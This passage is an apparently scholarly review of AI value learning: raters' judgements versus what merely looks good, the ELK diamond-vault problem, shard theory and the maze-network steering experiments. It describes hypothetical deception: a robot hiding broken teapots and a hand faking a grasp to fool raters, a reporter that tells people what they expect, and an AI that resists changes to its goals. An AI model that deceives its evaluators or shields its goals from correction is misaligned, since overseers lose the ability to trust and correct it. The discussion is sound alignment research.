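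Byrnes proposes a similar edit in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*. Designers could show an AI videos, record which activations appear when a character says "human flourishing", and then give those activations a very high value. Byrnes compares this to what happens when someone's hero declares that the moon is wonderful. The fan begins to like anything to do with the moon, including trading cards and space missions, and would oppose a villain's plan to blow it up.

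Byrnes notes that those activations might instead mean "person saying the words 'human flourishing'". He suggests checking when else they appear and what they connect to. He also thinks the concept could stop being coherent as the AI learns more or considers unfamiliar plans, in which case he plans to hope for the best.

### Good, and good on camera

The same ambiguity affects training on people's judgements. One LessWrong commenter observed that if "good" is a natural abstraction, so is "seems good but is actually bad", and anyone searching a model for "good" has to separate it from mixtures of the two. Another pointed out that a capable model will probably have several concepts of what different groups say about values. If the training data consist of what people say, at least one of these concepts is likely to fit the data better than the concept of the values themselves. Wentworth agreed,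 and said this was why he expected alignment by default to fail even if the natural abstraction hypothesis is true.

For example, suppose raters watch 1,000 recordings of a robot's work in the kitchen and mark each as good or bad.

| What happened | Recordings | Good for the owner | Seems good on camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen tidy, nothing broken | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| Flour all over the floor | 390 | No | No |
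| Kitchen tidy, broken teapot hidden in a cupboard | 8 | No | Yes |
| Jigsaw left out because the owner asked | 2 | Yes | No |

The two concepts agree on 990 recordings. If the raters never slip, "seems good" predicts every label and "good" gets ten wrong. If they slip at random with probability $e$, each of those ten recordings still favours "seems good" by an average of

$$(1-2e)\,\log_2\frac{1-e}{e} \text{ bits},$$

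where each bit doubles the odds. With slips on 5% of recordings, the ten together supply about 38 bits. A learner that weighed the evidence ideally would then choose "good" only if it had started out favouring that concept by about 300 billion to one.

Wentworth's window would exist if the raters were much noisier. If they made mistakes 40% of the time, the ten recordings would supply only 1.2 bits of evidence for "seems good", which a mild initial preference for "good" would outweigh. The data would still favor "good" over an irrelevant concept, such as whether it was raining, by about 57 bits. But with 100,000 recordings of the same kind, the evidence for "seems good" would grow to 117 bits. Collecting more data therefore closes the window unless the raters get worse. Averaging several raters' answers, as designers usually do to improve their data, would also close it.

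Even an error found in only ten recordings out of a thousand may become common once the robot plans for what will seem good. Among the 608 recordings that seem good, only eight, or 1.3%, contain a hidden teapot, but the robot has no reason to keep to that proportion. If hiding a broken teapot in the cupboard takes ten seconds and handling every teapot carefully takes ten minutes, the robot will choose to hide the ones it breaks.

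A designer can break some teapots on purpose, hide them and label those recordings correctly. The concept "seems good on camera" then no longer fits all the labels, but "seems good to the designer" does. The designer knows about the teapots she hid, but not about anything that fooled her.

### A reporter for what the model knows

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) studies this difficulty in a setting with no disputed values. An AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes a camera's view and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People judge the predicted video, and the AI looks for actions that lead to videos they like. Some of those actions might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The predictor can predict that video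 correctly only if its internal variables somehow reflect the tampering.

The designers therefore add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal variables to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer, and hope it will answer honestly in harder ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human ones. For example, if the predictor records what occupies each point in space, the translator locates the diamond and reports that it is inside a robber's bag. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from watching the video and gives that answer.

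The translator and the simulator both give the right answer in every simple case, so they have the same training loss. When the thief puts up a picture, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe. If people mislabel even a few training cases, the simulator fits the data better because it also predicts their mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues deliberately set aside the complexity and incoherence of human values. The location of a diamond is a plain fact, and "diamond" is presumably as natural a concept as any. The problem in the kitchen example would therefore remain even if human values turned out to be simple, because people supply the labels, and a model that has learned how people judge things can predict the labels without referring to what they describe.

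Several proposals add a penalty or reward to training to favour the translator. Designers could penalise reporters that would work with many different predictors, since the translator depends on details of one predictor and the simulator needs only the video. But a dishonest reporter could learn to recognise its own predictor and give nonsense answers when connected to any other. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state. A simulator could get this reward by using the state as a source of random numbers to pick among the stories that fit the video.

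Designers could also check whether a reporter's answers are consistent across cases. If it describes tampering in one break-in but not in a nearly identical one where the tampering is harder to see, it is probably simulating people. Christiano and colleagues suspect that a reporter could learn to appear consistent, though they call their argument for this far from watertight.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" sought a method that works however training shapes the network, so a single conceivable failure was enough to reject a proposal. Christiano gave about a 50% chance that such a method exists. The report's counterexamples show that honest reporting isn't guaranteed, but they don't show how often real networks would learn to simulate people instead.

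### Reasons the intended concept might win

A commenter on *Article Review: Discovering Latent Knowledge* argues that imperfect grading need not produce a dishonest reporter. Rewards strengthen whichever computations were active when the reward arrived, so the claim that training will exploit every grading mistake needs further argument. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the lowest-loss solution as inevitable, but it doesn't establish which computations training would strengthen.

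One proposed answer is that the intended concept may be more strongly represented. When a trained output layer reads activations $h_i$, each weight changes in proportion to the activation it multiplies:

$$\Delta w_i \propto (y - \hat y)\,h_i,$$

where $y$ is the label (1 or 0) and $\hat y$ the predicted probability. Suppose "good" registers as $+3$ or $-3$ in the robot's network and "seems good" as $+1$ or $-1$. If the weights start at zero and the raters never slip, the first pass through the 1,000 recordings gives "good" almost nine times as much influence on the output as "seems good". Shown a hidden teapot, the robot would call the result bad, although the raters had called it good.

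This advantage may disappear with further training. Soon most of the remaining error comes from the ten recordings on which the concepts disagree, and each of them pushes the weights towards "seems good". The model can fit all 1,000 labels only if "seems good" influences its output more than "good" does. A strong representation therefore helps most if training stops early or if the disagreements are too rare to matter.

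The commenter who made the proposal offered it as a guess, and also guessed that a concept's strength grows with the number of training examples that require it. If the second guess is right, training on text may do little to strengthen the concept "good". Most writing records what somebody thought had happened, so a model that predicts text needs concepts of how things seem to people at least as often as it needs concepts of how they turned out. Researchers could test the proposal by measuring how strongly a network represents each concept before training on judgements, then checking whether the stronger concept determines how the network handles cases where the two disagree.

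### One concept, several or none

Even a perfect method for separating "good" from "seems good" would need examples of the right target, and people use "human values" to mean several things. *Don't Use the Phrase "Human Values"* advises writers to say whether they mean their own preferences, those most people share, those people would have after reflection, or moral goodness. Wentworth defends the vague term in *The Ambiguity Of "Human Values" Is A Feature, Not A Bug* (2025) because it lets people discuss the rest of the alignment problem without first agreeing on the target. The vague term works in conversation, but someone training a probe has to label examples, and the different meanings call for different labels.

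The labels also depend on who assigns them. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, criticises most earlier alignment work for assuming that preferences are monolithic. Klingefjord (2024), in *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, points out that two people may both value freedom but understand it in entirely different ways. The robot's owner and her flatmate may likewise agree that chores should be fair, but one means equal time and the other means that whoever cooks shouldn't wash up. A model might have one direction for "fair" that predicts how both use the word in most sentences, but the robot couldn't work out from that direction whose turn it was.

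In *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (2025), Wentworth separates what people value from what they call good. He thinks people can find their values by noticing what they yearn for when they imagine it. The shared idea of goodness, in his view, consists of messages about what other people should value. If he is right, a model trained on text may have a much clearer concept of goodness than of anyone's values, because text contains those messages but mostly leaves out the yearning.

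Commenters objected that Wentworth's test gives the wrong results. One values helping sick friends on reflection, but feels only annoyance, not yearning, at the thought of shopping for them. Another asked about a sadist who enjoys torturing animals and has been taught that it is wrong. Wentworth accepted that if nearly everyone enjoyed torturing animals, then by the standard of their own values, people should do it. Anyone who rejects that conclusion will want the robot to aim at something other than values in his sense.

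Wentworth and Lorell had earlier tried to explain what kind of thing a person's values are. *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* (2024) proposes that people treat the brain's reward signals as evidence about their own values. For example, someone tries escamoles, enjoys them and concludes that they are good. Then she learns that they are ant larvae and feels disgusted. On reflection, she attributes the disgust to an inborn aversion to eating insects and discounts it as evidence, as she would discount the reading from a thermometer left in the sun.

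On this view, values exist to the extent that they help compress the reward signals. *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (2024) compares them to Harry Potter, whom readers can learn more about and make predictions about even though he doesn't exist. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that people's reward signals may not compress well this way, in which case there would be no values to find.

A commenter described rats that dislike very salty food until they are deprived of salt, and then like it. The rats' values might have changed, or they might have valued a stable body chemistry all along. On the compression account, the better description is whichever one compresses the rewards more. Another commenter raised a harder case. A child with hard-working friends comes to find dutiful work rewarding, but with different parents the same child would have come to love puzzles. The compression account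 can describe the adult's values in either case, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to endorse the influences that produced them.

Values may also be spread through a mind so that no single concept captures them. Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* (2024), argues that a person's values include more than her brain's explicit representations of how useful an action is or how rewarding an outcome is. Rousse (2025), in *Who Cares About Values?*, goes further, calling "human values" an inadequate abstraction and offering care as an alternative. By contrast, de Font-Reaulx argues that human values have a structure that would help an AI predict the ones it hasn't observed. If so, the robot could do without a single direction for everything its owner wants, as long as it had the concepts that make up her wants and knew how they fit together.

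Understanding what its owner wants would not make a robot care about her. Two chess players can share every concept they use to understand the board, such as material advantage and king safety, and still want opposite results. A robot with an excellent concept of what its owner wants could use it to clean up before she got home, or to hide the mess in a cupboard she never opens.

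## Shard theory: values as learned, context-dependent influences

People can also understand things before they care about them. A child may know what sharing is long before she wants to share. In the essay sequence *Shard Theory*, Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) explain how human learners might come to want things they understand, and suggest that trained networks may do so in a similar way. The podcast AXRP (2023) introduced shard theory as a perspective that focuses on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. Pope thinks the human case deserves most of the attention. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, which judges the theory's parts separately, reports his tentative guess that the human case supplies 60% of the evidence on how a learner's goals relate to its training signal.

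### A child and a sweet

Shard theory makes three assumptions about the brain. The first, as in Byrnes's model, is that most of its circuits, including those of the cortex, start out more or less random. The second is that the brain learns a model of the world through self-supervised learning, in which the data supply the right answers. For example, it predicts what is at the edge of vision and checks when the eyes move there. The third is that the brain also does reinforcement learning. Simple inherited circuits respond to crude signals such as sugar on the tongue by releasing reward, which strengthens the thoughts and actions that led to it.

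*Shard Theory: An Overview* (Udell, 2022) describes a baby who gets a lollipop onto his tongue by luck. The sugar activates his reward circuits, which have no way to identify which of his many computations led to it. Udell suggests they might follow a crude rule, such as strengthening every computation that was active in the last 30 seconds but not just before that. One of those computations linked a bright red disc in the middle of the baby's view to a grabbing movement, so he is more likely to grab the next red disc he sees. Later, crying happens to bring a red disc within reach, and the reward strengthens the crying and the grabbing together. The rule also strengthens random twitches, but these don't reliably lead to more sugar, so at most a few survive as tics.

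By the age of six, the boy has concepts of sweets, shops, pocket money and his grandmother's handbag. When he eats a sweet, the reward now strengthens thoughts like "the shop is on the way home" and "Gran usually has some". After thousands of these rewards, he has many computations that steer him towards sweets in different situations.

Pope and Turner call this collection a shard, and its members belong together because they all led to the same kind of reward. The term is broader than "value", since few people would list doughnuts among their values but many have a doughnut shard. In CHAI's example, the reward comes from seeing a friend smile. The reward strengthens the thoughts that came before it, such as deciding to tell a joke, and over time these thoughts form a friendship shard.

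### Bids, plans and second thoughts

Several shards are often active at once. Pope and Turner describe them as bidding for actions, which a network could do by simple addition. In the version that *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* sets out, each active shard $j$ adds an amount $b_j(a,c)$ to the score of action $a$ in context $c$, and the total scores determine the probabilities:

$$P(a \mid c) = \frac{\exp\big(\sum_j b_j(a,c)\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\sum_j b_j(a',c)\big)}.$$

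Suppose the boy is walking past the shop with a friend who wants to get home. The sweets in the window activate his sweet shard, which adds 2 to the score for going in, while his friendship shard adds 1.5 to the score for walking on. He goes in 62% of the time. One street later he could still turn back, but he can no longer see the sweets, so the sweet shard adds only 0.2 and the probability that he goes in falls to 21%.

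The neuroscientist Stephan Guyenet describes a similar arrangement in the lamprey, a primitive fish. Different brain regions each bid for one behaviour, such as fleeing or building a nest, and a structure called the striatum lets the strongest bid through. This is evidence that brains can choose by bidding, but not that the bidders have to be learned.

Older children also plan, so a shard can respond to where the world model predicts a plan will lead. The sweet shard may, for example, favour a detour to a shop three streets away. Proponents expect most shards to respond to things in the world model, such as sweets, rather than to raw sensations or reward itself. They also expect reinforcement to make children follow plans more consistently, because a boy who keeps turning back halfway gets neither the sweets nor the company. The theory doesn't specify how the planner combines the shards'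 bids.

Once people can predict their own reactions, some shards can work against others. Udell imagines someone who dislikes her own egotistical streak and turns down an offer from a top law school because she expects a legal career to strengthen it. If her goals were fixed, this would be a strange choice, since the money she would earn would help her achieve them. Most people avoid heroin for a similar reason. They know it would be intensely rewarding, and that afterwards they would no longer care about what they care about now.

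Udell suggests that shards could also settle on a common rule that gives each shard what it favours in the contexts where that shard is active. He compares this to looking for a moral philosophy that matches all of one's intuitions. Nothing determines what the rule implies outside those contexts. This is a problem for the fifth premise of the argument for easy value learning, because a powerful system may spend much of its time outside them.

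### Reward as a force that shapes the learner

Turner argues that reward is not the optimisation target of a trained agent, meaning that training with reward need not produce an agent that wants reward. He counts an agent as a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. For example, a boy who optimised for reward would swap all his sweets for a device that activated his reward circuits.

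The simplest policy-gradient method, a common way to train networks by reinforcement, shows what Turner has in mind. After each action, the network's weights $\theta$ change by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

where $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability the network gave to action $a$ in situation $s$, $R$ is the reward that followed, and $\eta$ is a small constant. The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ points in the direction that makes the action more likely, and the reward determines how far the weights move that way. The network doesn't have to represent the reward or receive it as an input.

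Suppose the boy's score for grabbing a sweet is a weighted sum of the activations $x_i$ of his concepts. As with the output layer trained on raters' labels, each weight changes in proportion to the activation it multiplies:

$$\Delta w_i = \eta\,R\,\big(1 - P(\text{grab})\big)\,x_i.$$

Let $\eta = 0.5$, $R = 1$ and $P(\text{grab}) = 0.2$. The concept "sweet in front of me" has an activation of 1 and gains 0.4. "The wall is blue" has an activation of 0.1 and gains 0.04. He hasn't thought "this will set off my reward circuits", so that concept gains nothing.

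The equation also shows why a simple reward attaches motivation to concepts the learner already has. The boy's inherited circuits detect only sugar, yet he comes to want things like shops and handbags because those concepts were active when the sugar arrived. Udell points out that a network can't have a shard for a concept it doesn't represent. Over many updates, reinforcement also changes a network's deeper layers and can build new concepts there, but this takes longer than connecting an existing one.

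Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot eventually works out that the button triggers the changes to its network, and it could press the button itself. But past rewards strengthened its thoughts about rubbish, and pressing the button would train it to press the button instead of putting rubbish in the bin. If the robot cares about rubbish, it therefore has a reason not to press the button.

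Some reinforcement learning methods are mathematically guaranteed, under certain conditions, to find the policy with the most reward. Turner argues that those conditions don't hold in the real world, where a robot that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. If they did hold, people would inevitably travel to the other side of the world to take a sufficiently rewarding drug. Others argue that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in a maze, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive success but produced people who mostly care about other things.

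These arguments show that reward-seeking isn't inevitable, but not that it is rare. Lawrence Chan points out that as training covers more tasks, fewer things accompany reward in all of them, so agents that pursue an imperfect proxy will do worse than agents that pursue reward directly. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* adds that an agent with a strong built-in bonus for exploring might become curious about its own reward register. Turner himself thinks that most people, given a choice between pizza without the pleasure of eating it and the pleasure alone, would take the pleasure unless they were very hungry.

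In 2025 he made a larger concession, accepting that a language model can have thoughts like "if I put the rubbish away, I'll get reward" early in its reinforcement training, because it has already learned from a lot of text, and that the training may well strengthen them. In that case, $x_i$ for reward in the equation is no longer zero. Three years earlier he had seen no more reason for an untrained agent to think this than to think "if I put the rubbish away, the wall will be blue".

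### Caring about the work or about the marks

The fifth premise describes the danger that a hard search will find where a score and the real values diverge. Turner thinks this danger comes from designing an agent to look for plans that an evaluator, or grader, will rate highly. Suppose the boy's mother wants him to work hard at school. If she makes him care about doing what she would judge to be hard work, he has a reason to look for anything that fools her, and she has to judge every plan he can think of correctly. If she instead makes him care about the work itself, he may still misjudge how hard he is working, but he isn't looking for ways to misjudge it.

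Comparing more plans also tends to make the best-looking one more overrated. Suppose all the plans are equally good, and the errors in rating them follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking of three plans is then worse than it seems by 0.85 on average, while the best-looking of a million is worse by about 4.9. Turner observes that a bad mood may lead him to choose the wrong one of three research directions, but he doesn't expect that mistake to kill him.

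Turner also thinks that values can be rough. The sweet shard might include one computation that makes the boy grab a sweet he can see, another that plans a trip to the shop when he is hungry, and another that makes his mouth water at the word "sweets". Someone who lost the last of these would still value sweets. He calls it a type error to talk of maximising such a value, because it is a set of influences on decisions and doesn't assign a score to outcomes. The input that most strongly activated the relevant neurons would probably be bizarre and contain no sweets.

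This is a reasonable answer to the fear that every small error in a value is fatal. It doesn't apply if a whole value is missing, and Turner agrees that a superintelligence that cared about paperclips but not people would kill everyone.

The answer also depends on how well the agent knows itself. In Turner's sketch of a program for a diamond-seeking agent, the agent generates five changes to its current plan at a time and accepts the first that its diamond shard rates as an improvement. This is still a search for higher ratings, though a local one. Unless the agent can foresee which lines of thought would fool it, and avoid them as bad for diamond production, it could exploit its own values by accident.

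Some trained systems do contain graders. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* mentions MuZero, a game-playing program that seems to search for actions with a high predicted value. A commenter replied that such systems use the grader as a tool, and that their computations are mainly about things like pressuring the opponent's queen.

### A plan for making diamonds

Turner has outlined how designers might train an AI to make many diamonds. He chose diamonds to avoid the complexity of human values. In his story the AI also kills everyone. He accepts this outcome because he aims only to show that simple training could produce a chosen goal. The story has four main steps.

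1. Designers train a network to predict data about the world and to imitate people, including people who are going after diamonds. The network acquires a concept of diamond.

2. They reward it for approaching diamonds and penalise it for approaching other objects that they put in the same places. The updates attach a tendency to approach to the concept of diamond.

3. They set harder tasks, such as mazes and games of chess, and always put a diamond at the end. The system learns to plan, and because every reward involves a diamond, the diamond shard grows stronger than the rest.

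4. The system comes to understand its own training. It avoids changes that would make it care less about diamonds, and its shards settle their conflicts by merging into one consistent set of goals.

Step 2 requires "diamond" to be a natural concept. The early rewards fit "gem" and "shiny object" just as well, and the substitute objects can rule these out only if the network has a separate concept of diamond for the updates to attach to. Turner says this concept should exist to the extent that the natural abstraction hypothesis is true. He also expects the updates to favour simple rules built from concepts that are already active.

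If Turner is right, nobody has to define a diamond. The machine Soares described lost its goal when a new theory of physics had no carbon atoms in it, but Turner's would still be drawn to whatever most resembled a typical diamond. However, Turner lists changes of ontology among the open problems. A system might believe it is a robot and then discover it is running on a server farm, and it is unclear what being near a diamond would then mean to it.

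A commenter raised the same problem as in the kitchen recordings: trainers make mistakes, so a concept of how they hand out rewards would fit the data better than "diamond" does. Turner replied that occasional mistakes should only weaken the diamond shard slightly, and asked why the network would learn to act on a concept of labelling when it already had a concept of diamond. Another comment pointed out that training has to build "approaching a diamond" out of several concepts, including one of the robot's own body, so the intended goal has less of an initial advantage than Turner suggests.

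Soares, in *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, doubts that the AI's goals would be mainly about diamonds. He argues that tasks hard enough to require thought would also reward things like understanding the world and using memory efficiently, and that any goal related to diamonds might split into liking glitter, cut stones or being close to a diamond. Turner replies that he expects shards like these to form alongside the diamond shard, not instead of it. He agrees that the diamond shard not forming properly is one of the main ways the plan could fail, but thinks fairly simple changes to the training would probably fix this.

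### Which shards survive

Soares also worries about what happens when the system reflects on its goals. He gives the example of someone who loves mocking a rival group and feels slightly uneasy about it. The enjoyment is much stronger, but the unease may be what remains after reflection, so a value's strength doesn't reliably predict whether it will last. Turner replied that a taste for mockery is at risk because it directly conflicts with other powerful values, such as kindness. A strong diamond shard would weigh against any plan to adopt goals that led to fewer diamonds. Another commenter thinks a shard's survival depends on how closely it is tied to the planning involved in reflection. That would favour a drive to do science or seek power over an urge triggered by seeing ice cream.

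Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has a related concern about what he calls value systematisation. An agent systematises its values when it comes to treat earlier ones as special cases of a simpler, broader value, much as a utilitarian treats honesty as a means to happiness. Ngo complained that advocates of shard theory were so determined to rebut the picture of a rational maximiser that they ignored the most interesting question, how rational agents emerge from shards. Turner answered that he had written about it but had burned out before getting past the introductory material.

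Turner's story ends with a single stable utility function, so he and his critics both expect some agents to become coherent. Chan describes one way this could happen. A shard that can plan may steer the agent away from situations that activate other shards, as when the boy grows up and takes a different street to avoid the sweet shop. The other shards then get no reinforcement and lose influence. Turner and his critics disagree about whether the final goals would still resemble the agent's original values, and shard theory doesn't yet provide a way to predict this.

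Udell thinks even partial success would be very valuable. If a system had a few human values among many alien ones, those few might bargain for a small share of the future, and even a small share could be enormous. But this would help only if the human values were among those that survived.

### Genes, language and other people

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller rejects the assumption that most of the brain starts out random. He cites evidence on heritability, the share of a trait's variation within a population that is due to genetic differences. A 2015 analysis of 17,804 traits in more than 14 million pairs of twins found an average heritability of 49%. Political values are about 40% heritable, and religious and moral attitudes are heritable too. Growing up in the same family usually has little effect. Miller also argues that shard theory implies heritability should fall as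 people gain experience, but the heritability of intelligence rises from about 20% in infancy to 80% in adulthood.

Turner had already answered a similar point from a reader, arguing that mathematical ability is heritable even though the genome probably doesn't contain any mathematics. Genes might affect how quickly certain brain regions learn or how their neurons are first connected. Similarly, a boy with an unusually strong response to sugar would develop a stronger sweet shard through ordinary learning, and so would his identical twin in another home. Heritability could also rise with age because older children choose more of their own experiences.

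The twin studies are therefore compatible with learned values, but they count against any version of the theory in which the inherited reward circuits are much the same in everyone. The small effect of family is harder to reconcile with learned values. If experience forms values, children who grow up together should become more alike, unless most of the experiences that matter are ones they don't share. Heritability, like a factor analysis of survey answers, also leaves out whatever people have in common.

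Beren Millidge, a researcher in neuroscience and machine learning, gives language and society a larger role, arguing that what people call their values are mostly verbal concepts absorbed from their culture. For instance, it would be hard to identify the rewards that taught someone to believe firmly in freedom of speech. Shard theory can accommodate some of this, because children learn language partly by prediction and find approval rewarding. But if Millidge is right, prediction explains much of what the theory attributes to reward.

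ErisApprentice (2024), in *Shard Theory - is it true for humans?*, compares the theory with research in psychology and neuroscience. ErisApprentice concludes that the theory's emphasis on context fits what psychologists know about conditioning, but that the theory leaves out top-down influences on learning. For example, a child who hears that some sweets were stolen may stop wanting them without ever tasting one.

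A commenter on LessWrong suggested that cooperative shards grow because people live among others who keep responding to their behaviour, and doubted that this would work for a much more powerful being. Turner replied that those responses matter because of the rewards they trigger in the brain, and that an AI's designers can supply rewards directly. The commenter objected that rewards from people also reinforce behaviour that deceives them. For instance, a robot hand rewarded for picking up an object might learn to place itself in front of the camera so that it only appears to be holding the object.

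### Which claims can be wrong

Critics also complain that the theory predicts little. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* observes that "shard" is largely a name for computations that reinforcement has strengthened, rather than a claim that could be false. It adds that training will also strengthen some useless actions that happened to come just before a reward, and by definition these don't belong to any shard. Turner has said that calling shard theory a theory may have been a mistake. Chan notes that the theory has no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding one in a network.

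Some of the claims are still open to test, as becomes clear when they are taken one at a time.

| Claim | Can researchers test it? | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward strengthens the computations that led to it | Not usefully in networks, where the training method guarantees something close to it; in brains, yes | Lasting values in people that no reward or prediction could have taught |
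| Trained agents mostly care about things other than reward | Yes | Agents that regularly abandon a task when they can get the reward without it |
| Separate influences become active in different contexts | Yes, by examining a network's activations | A single evaluation that explains the agent's choices in every context |
| Networks with different architectures learn similar values from the same training | Yes | Different goals after identical data and rewards |
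| Designers can choose an agent's final values by planning its rewards | Yes, if they state their predictions before training | Goals that change with the random starting weights |
| Reflection merges shards into a stable set of goals | Only in agents that can reflect on their own training | Agents that reflect but stay inconsistent, or whose goals keep changing |

Chan is sceptical about architecture and planning the rewards, partly because small networks trained on arithmetic reach different internal solutions when their architecture or starting weights change. Those networks learned from correct answers rather than rewards, so they are only indirect evidence.

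Udell thinks one fact about people might falsify shard theory. Adults get better at learning from their mistakes, and can realise years later that a decision was bad without any new punishment. If crude inherited circuits assign all the credit and blame, a better understanding of the past shouldn't affect how they assign it. He suggests that people may influence their own learning by choosing what to think about, but admits this explains too little.

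Turner eventually stopped trying to extend the theory, partly because he hadn't yet confirmed one of its basic claims, that real systems develop several context-dependent influences. He decided to look for these influences in trained networks.

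## Tests of shard theory in trained networks

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), Turner's team looked inside a trained network for the separate, context-dependent influences that shard theory predicts. The network was one of a set that Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained to study goal misgeneralisation, in which a system stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend. Each network steers a mouse through a maze, and the mouse earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese.

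### The cheese and the corner

The network has 3.5 million weights and no memory of earlier steps. At each step it receives a picture of the whole maze and either moves the mouse one square or leaves it in place. Training ran for 200 million steps on 100,000 random mazes. The mouse always started at the bottom left, and the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right.

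Mini and colleagues then ran the network in 10,000 new mazes with the cheese placed anywhere. They kept the 5,239 mazes in which the cheese lay outside the usual block and the paths to the cheese and to the corner split at some point, which they call the decision square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. In many of the others it went towards the top right, and in some it went to neither.

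A simple statistical model with three distances as inputs predicted the mouse's choice correctly 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The mouse was more likely to go for the cheese when the cheese was near the corner, few steps from the decision square, or close to that square in a straight line.

The straight-line distance matters most for shard theory, because an efficient planner's choices would depend on how many steps away the cheese was, not on how close it was through a wall. The team had predicted the effect, reasoning that cheese nearby in the picture would activate cheese-seeking, much as sweets in a window activate the boy's sweet shard. But the evidence for it is thin. Removing the straight-line distance lowers the model's accuracy only to 81.7%. Across 13 of Langosco's networks, which differed in the size of the block that held the cheese during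 training, the effect was in the expected direction in nine, absent in three and reversed in one.

The distance from the cheese to the corner has a much clearer influence, and accuracy falls to 75.9% without it. The team's original forum post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), shows a mouse making a four-square detour for cheese near the corner. In another maze, with the cheese farther from the corner, it didn't make a two-square detour.

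### Eleven channels and two vectors

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly follows the layout of the maze, for a total of 32,768 activations. The researchers looked at pictures of these activations and found 11 channels with positive values where the cheese was.

To test whether these channels carry anything besides the cheese's position, Mini and colleagues replaced their activations with ones recorded in a different maze. The swap changed the mouse's most likely move at the decision square in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The second figure would be zero if the channels carried only the cheese's position. The gap was narrower for the average change in move probabilities over every square of 30 mazes, which was 1.26% with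 the cheese in a different place and 0.88% with it in the same place. Swapping eleven other channels, chosen at random, gave 0.54% and 0.60%.

The researchers could also redirect the mouse. When they set a single activation in one channel to a large positive value, the mouse often headed for the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They scored each attempt by the probabilities that the network gave to the $n$ correct moves from the start to the target:

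$$P_{\text{path}} = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\pi(a_i \mid s_i)\Big)^{1/n}.$$

On 13-by-13 mazes with no cheese, the average per-move score over all target squares was 0.647 when the team edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. These scores don't measure the share of attempts that succeeded. A mouse that made each correct move with probability 0.695 would complete a ten-move path without a mistake less than 3% of the time, though it could recover from a mistake and still arrive. When a reader asked about success in the largest mazes, Turner guessed about 50% for the top left and 14% for the bottom right, but he hadn't measured it. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits, so the network must have other cheese-seeking mechanisms that the team didn't find.

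The researchers also made a "cheese vector" by recording the layer's activations at the starting square with and without cheese in the maze, and taking the difference. Subtracting this vector at every step made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square. Random vectors of a similar size made its movements incoherent, so the effect wasn't just a result of disturbing the network. Adding the cheese vector did nothing. Adding a vector for the top-right corner drew the mouse to the corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the mouse away. In the mazes where they subtracted the cheese vector and added the corner vector at the same time, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner.

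### Wanting the cheese or seeing it

The team described the edited channel as part of the network's motivation to seek cheese. A commenter on the original post asked why it wasn't simply the network's belief about where the cheese is. If it were, editing it could send the mouse to the wrong place without changing how much it wants cheese. The cheese vector fits this reading well. It carries over to another maze only if the cheese there is within about two squares of its old position, and subtracting it often has the same effect as deleting the cheese from the picture. The mouse may still want cheese as much as before but not detect any.

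Turner answered that every motivation is made of parts that aren't motivations, and that whatever pulls the mouse towards a target includes the part that marks the target. The commenter also had a practical worry that if a system makes complicated plans, nobody can reliably predict what it will do after someone edits one of its beliefs. Turner agreed, and said he was more interested in how training forms motivations than in controlling a system this way.

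The maze result is evidence against one version of goal misgeneralisation, in which training selects for goals that earn full reward and other factors decide which of them the network learns. Turner points out that "go to the corner" would not have earned full reward, because a mouse that reached the five-by-five block still had to find the cheese inside it. The network nevertheless learned a tendency to move towards the corner. Another commenter doubted that anyone holds this version, since a network that memorised every training maze would also earn full reward and nobody expects networks to do that.

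The study is weaker evidence against the network having a single goal with several terms. If the network gave every square one score, which rose towards the corner and again near the cheese, the mouse would behave in much the same way. In the simplest version of shard theory, the shards' bids also add up to one score per action, so behaviour can't distinguish the two accounts. The independent effects of the two vectors suggest that the influences are separable, but two terms of a single goal could be separable too.

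The maze task also can't test whether trained agents seek reward, because the mouse can't get the reward without the cheese. One critic expects newer training methods, such as DreamerV3, to produce agents that look more like pure maximisers of reward, and has suggested trying DreamerV3 on the same task. The network also can't reflect on its own goals, so studying it gives no evidence about which shards would survive if it could.

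### Choosing where a behaviour is learned

If training strengthens whatever was active, designers might be able to choose which part of a network it strengthens. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this by giving each training example a mask $m$ of ones and zeros. The activations $h$ of a layer become

$$h' = m\,h + (1-m)\,\text{stop}(h),$$

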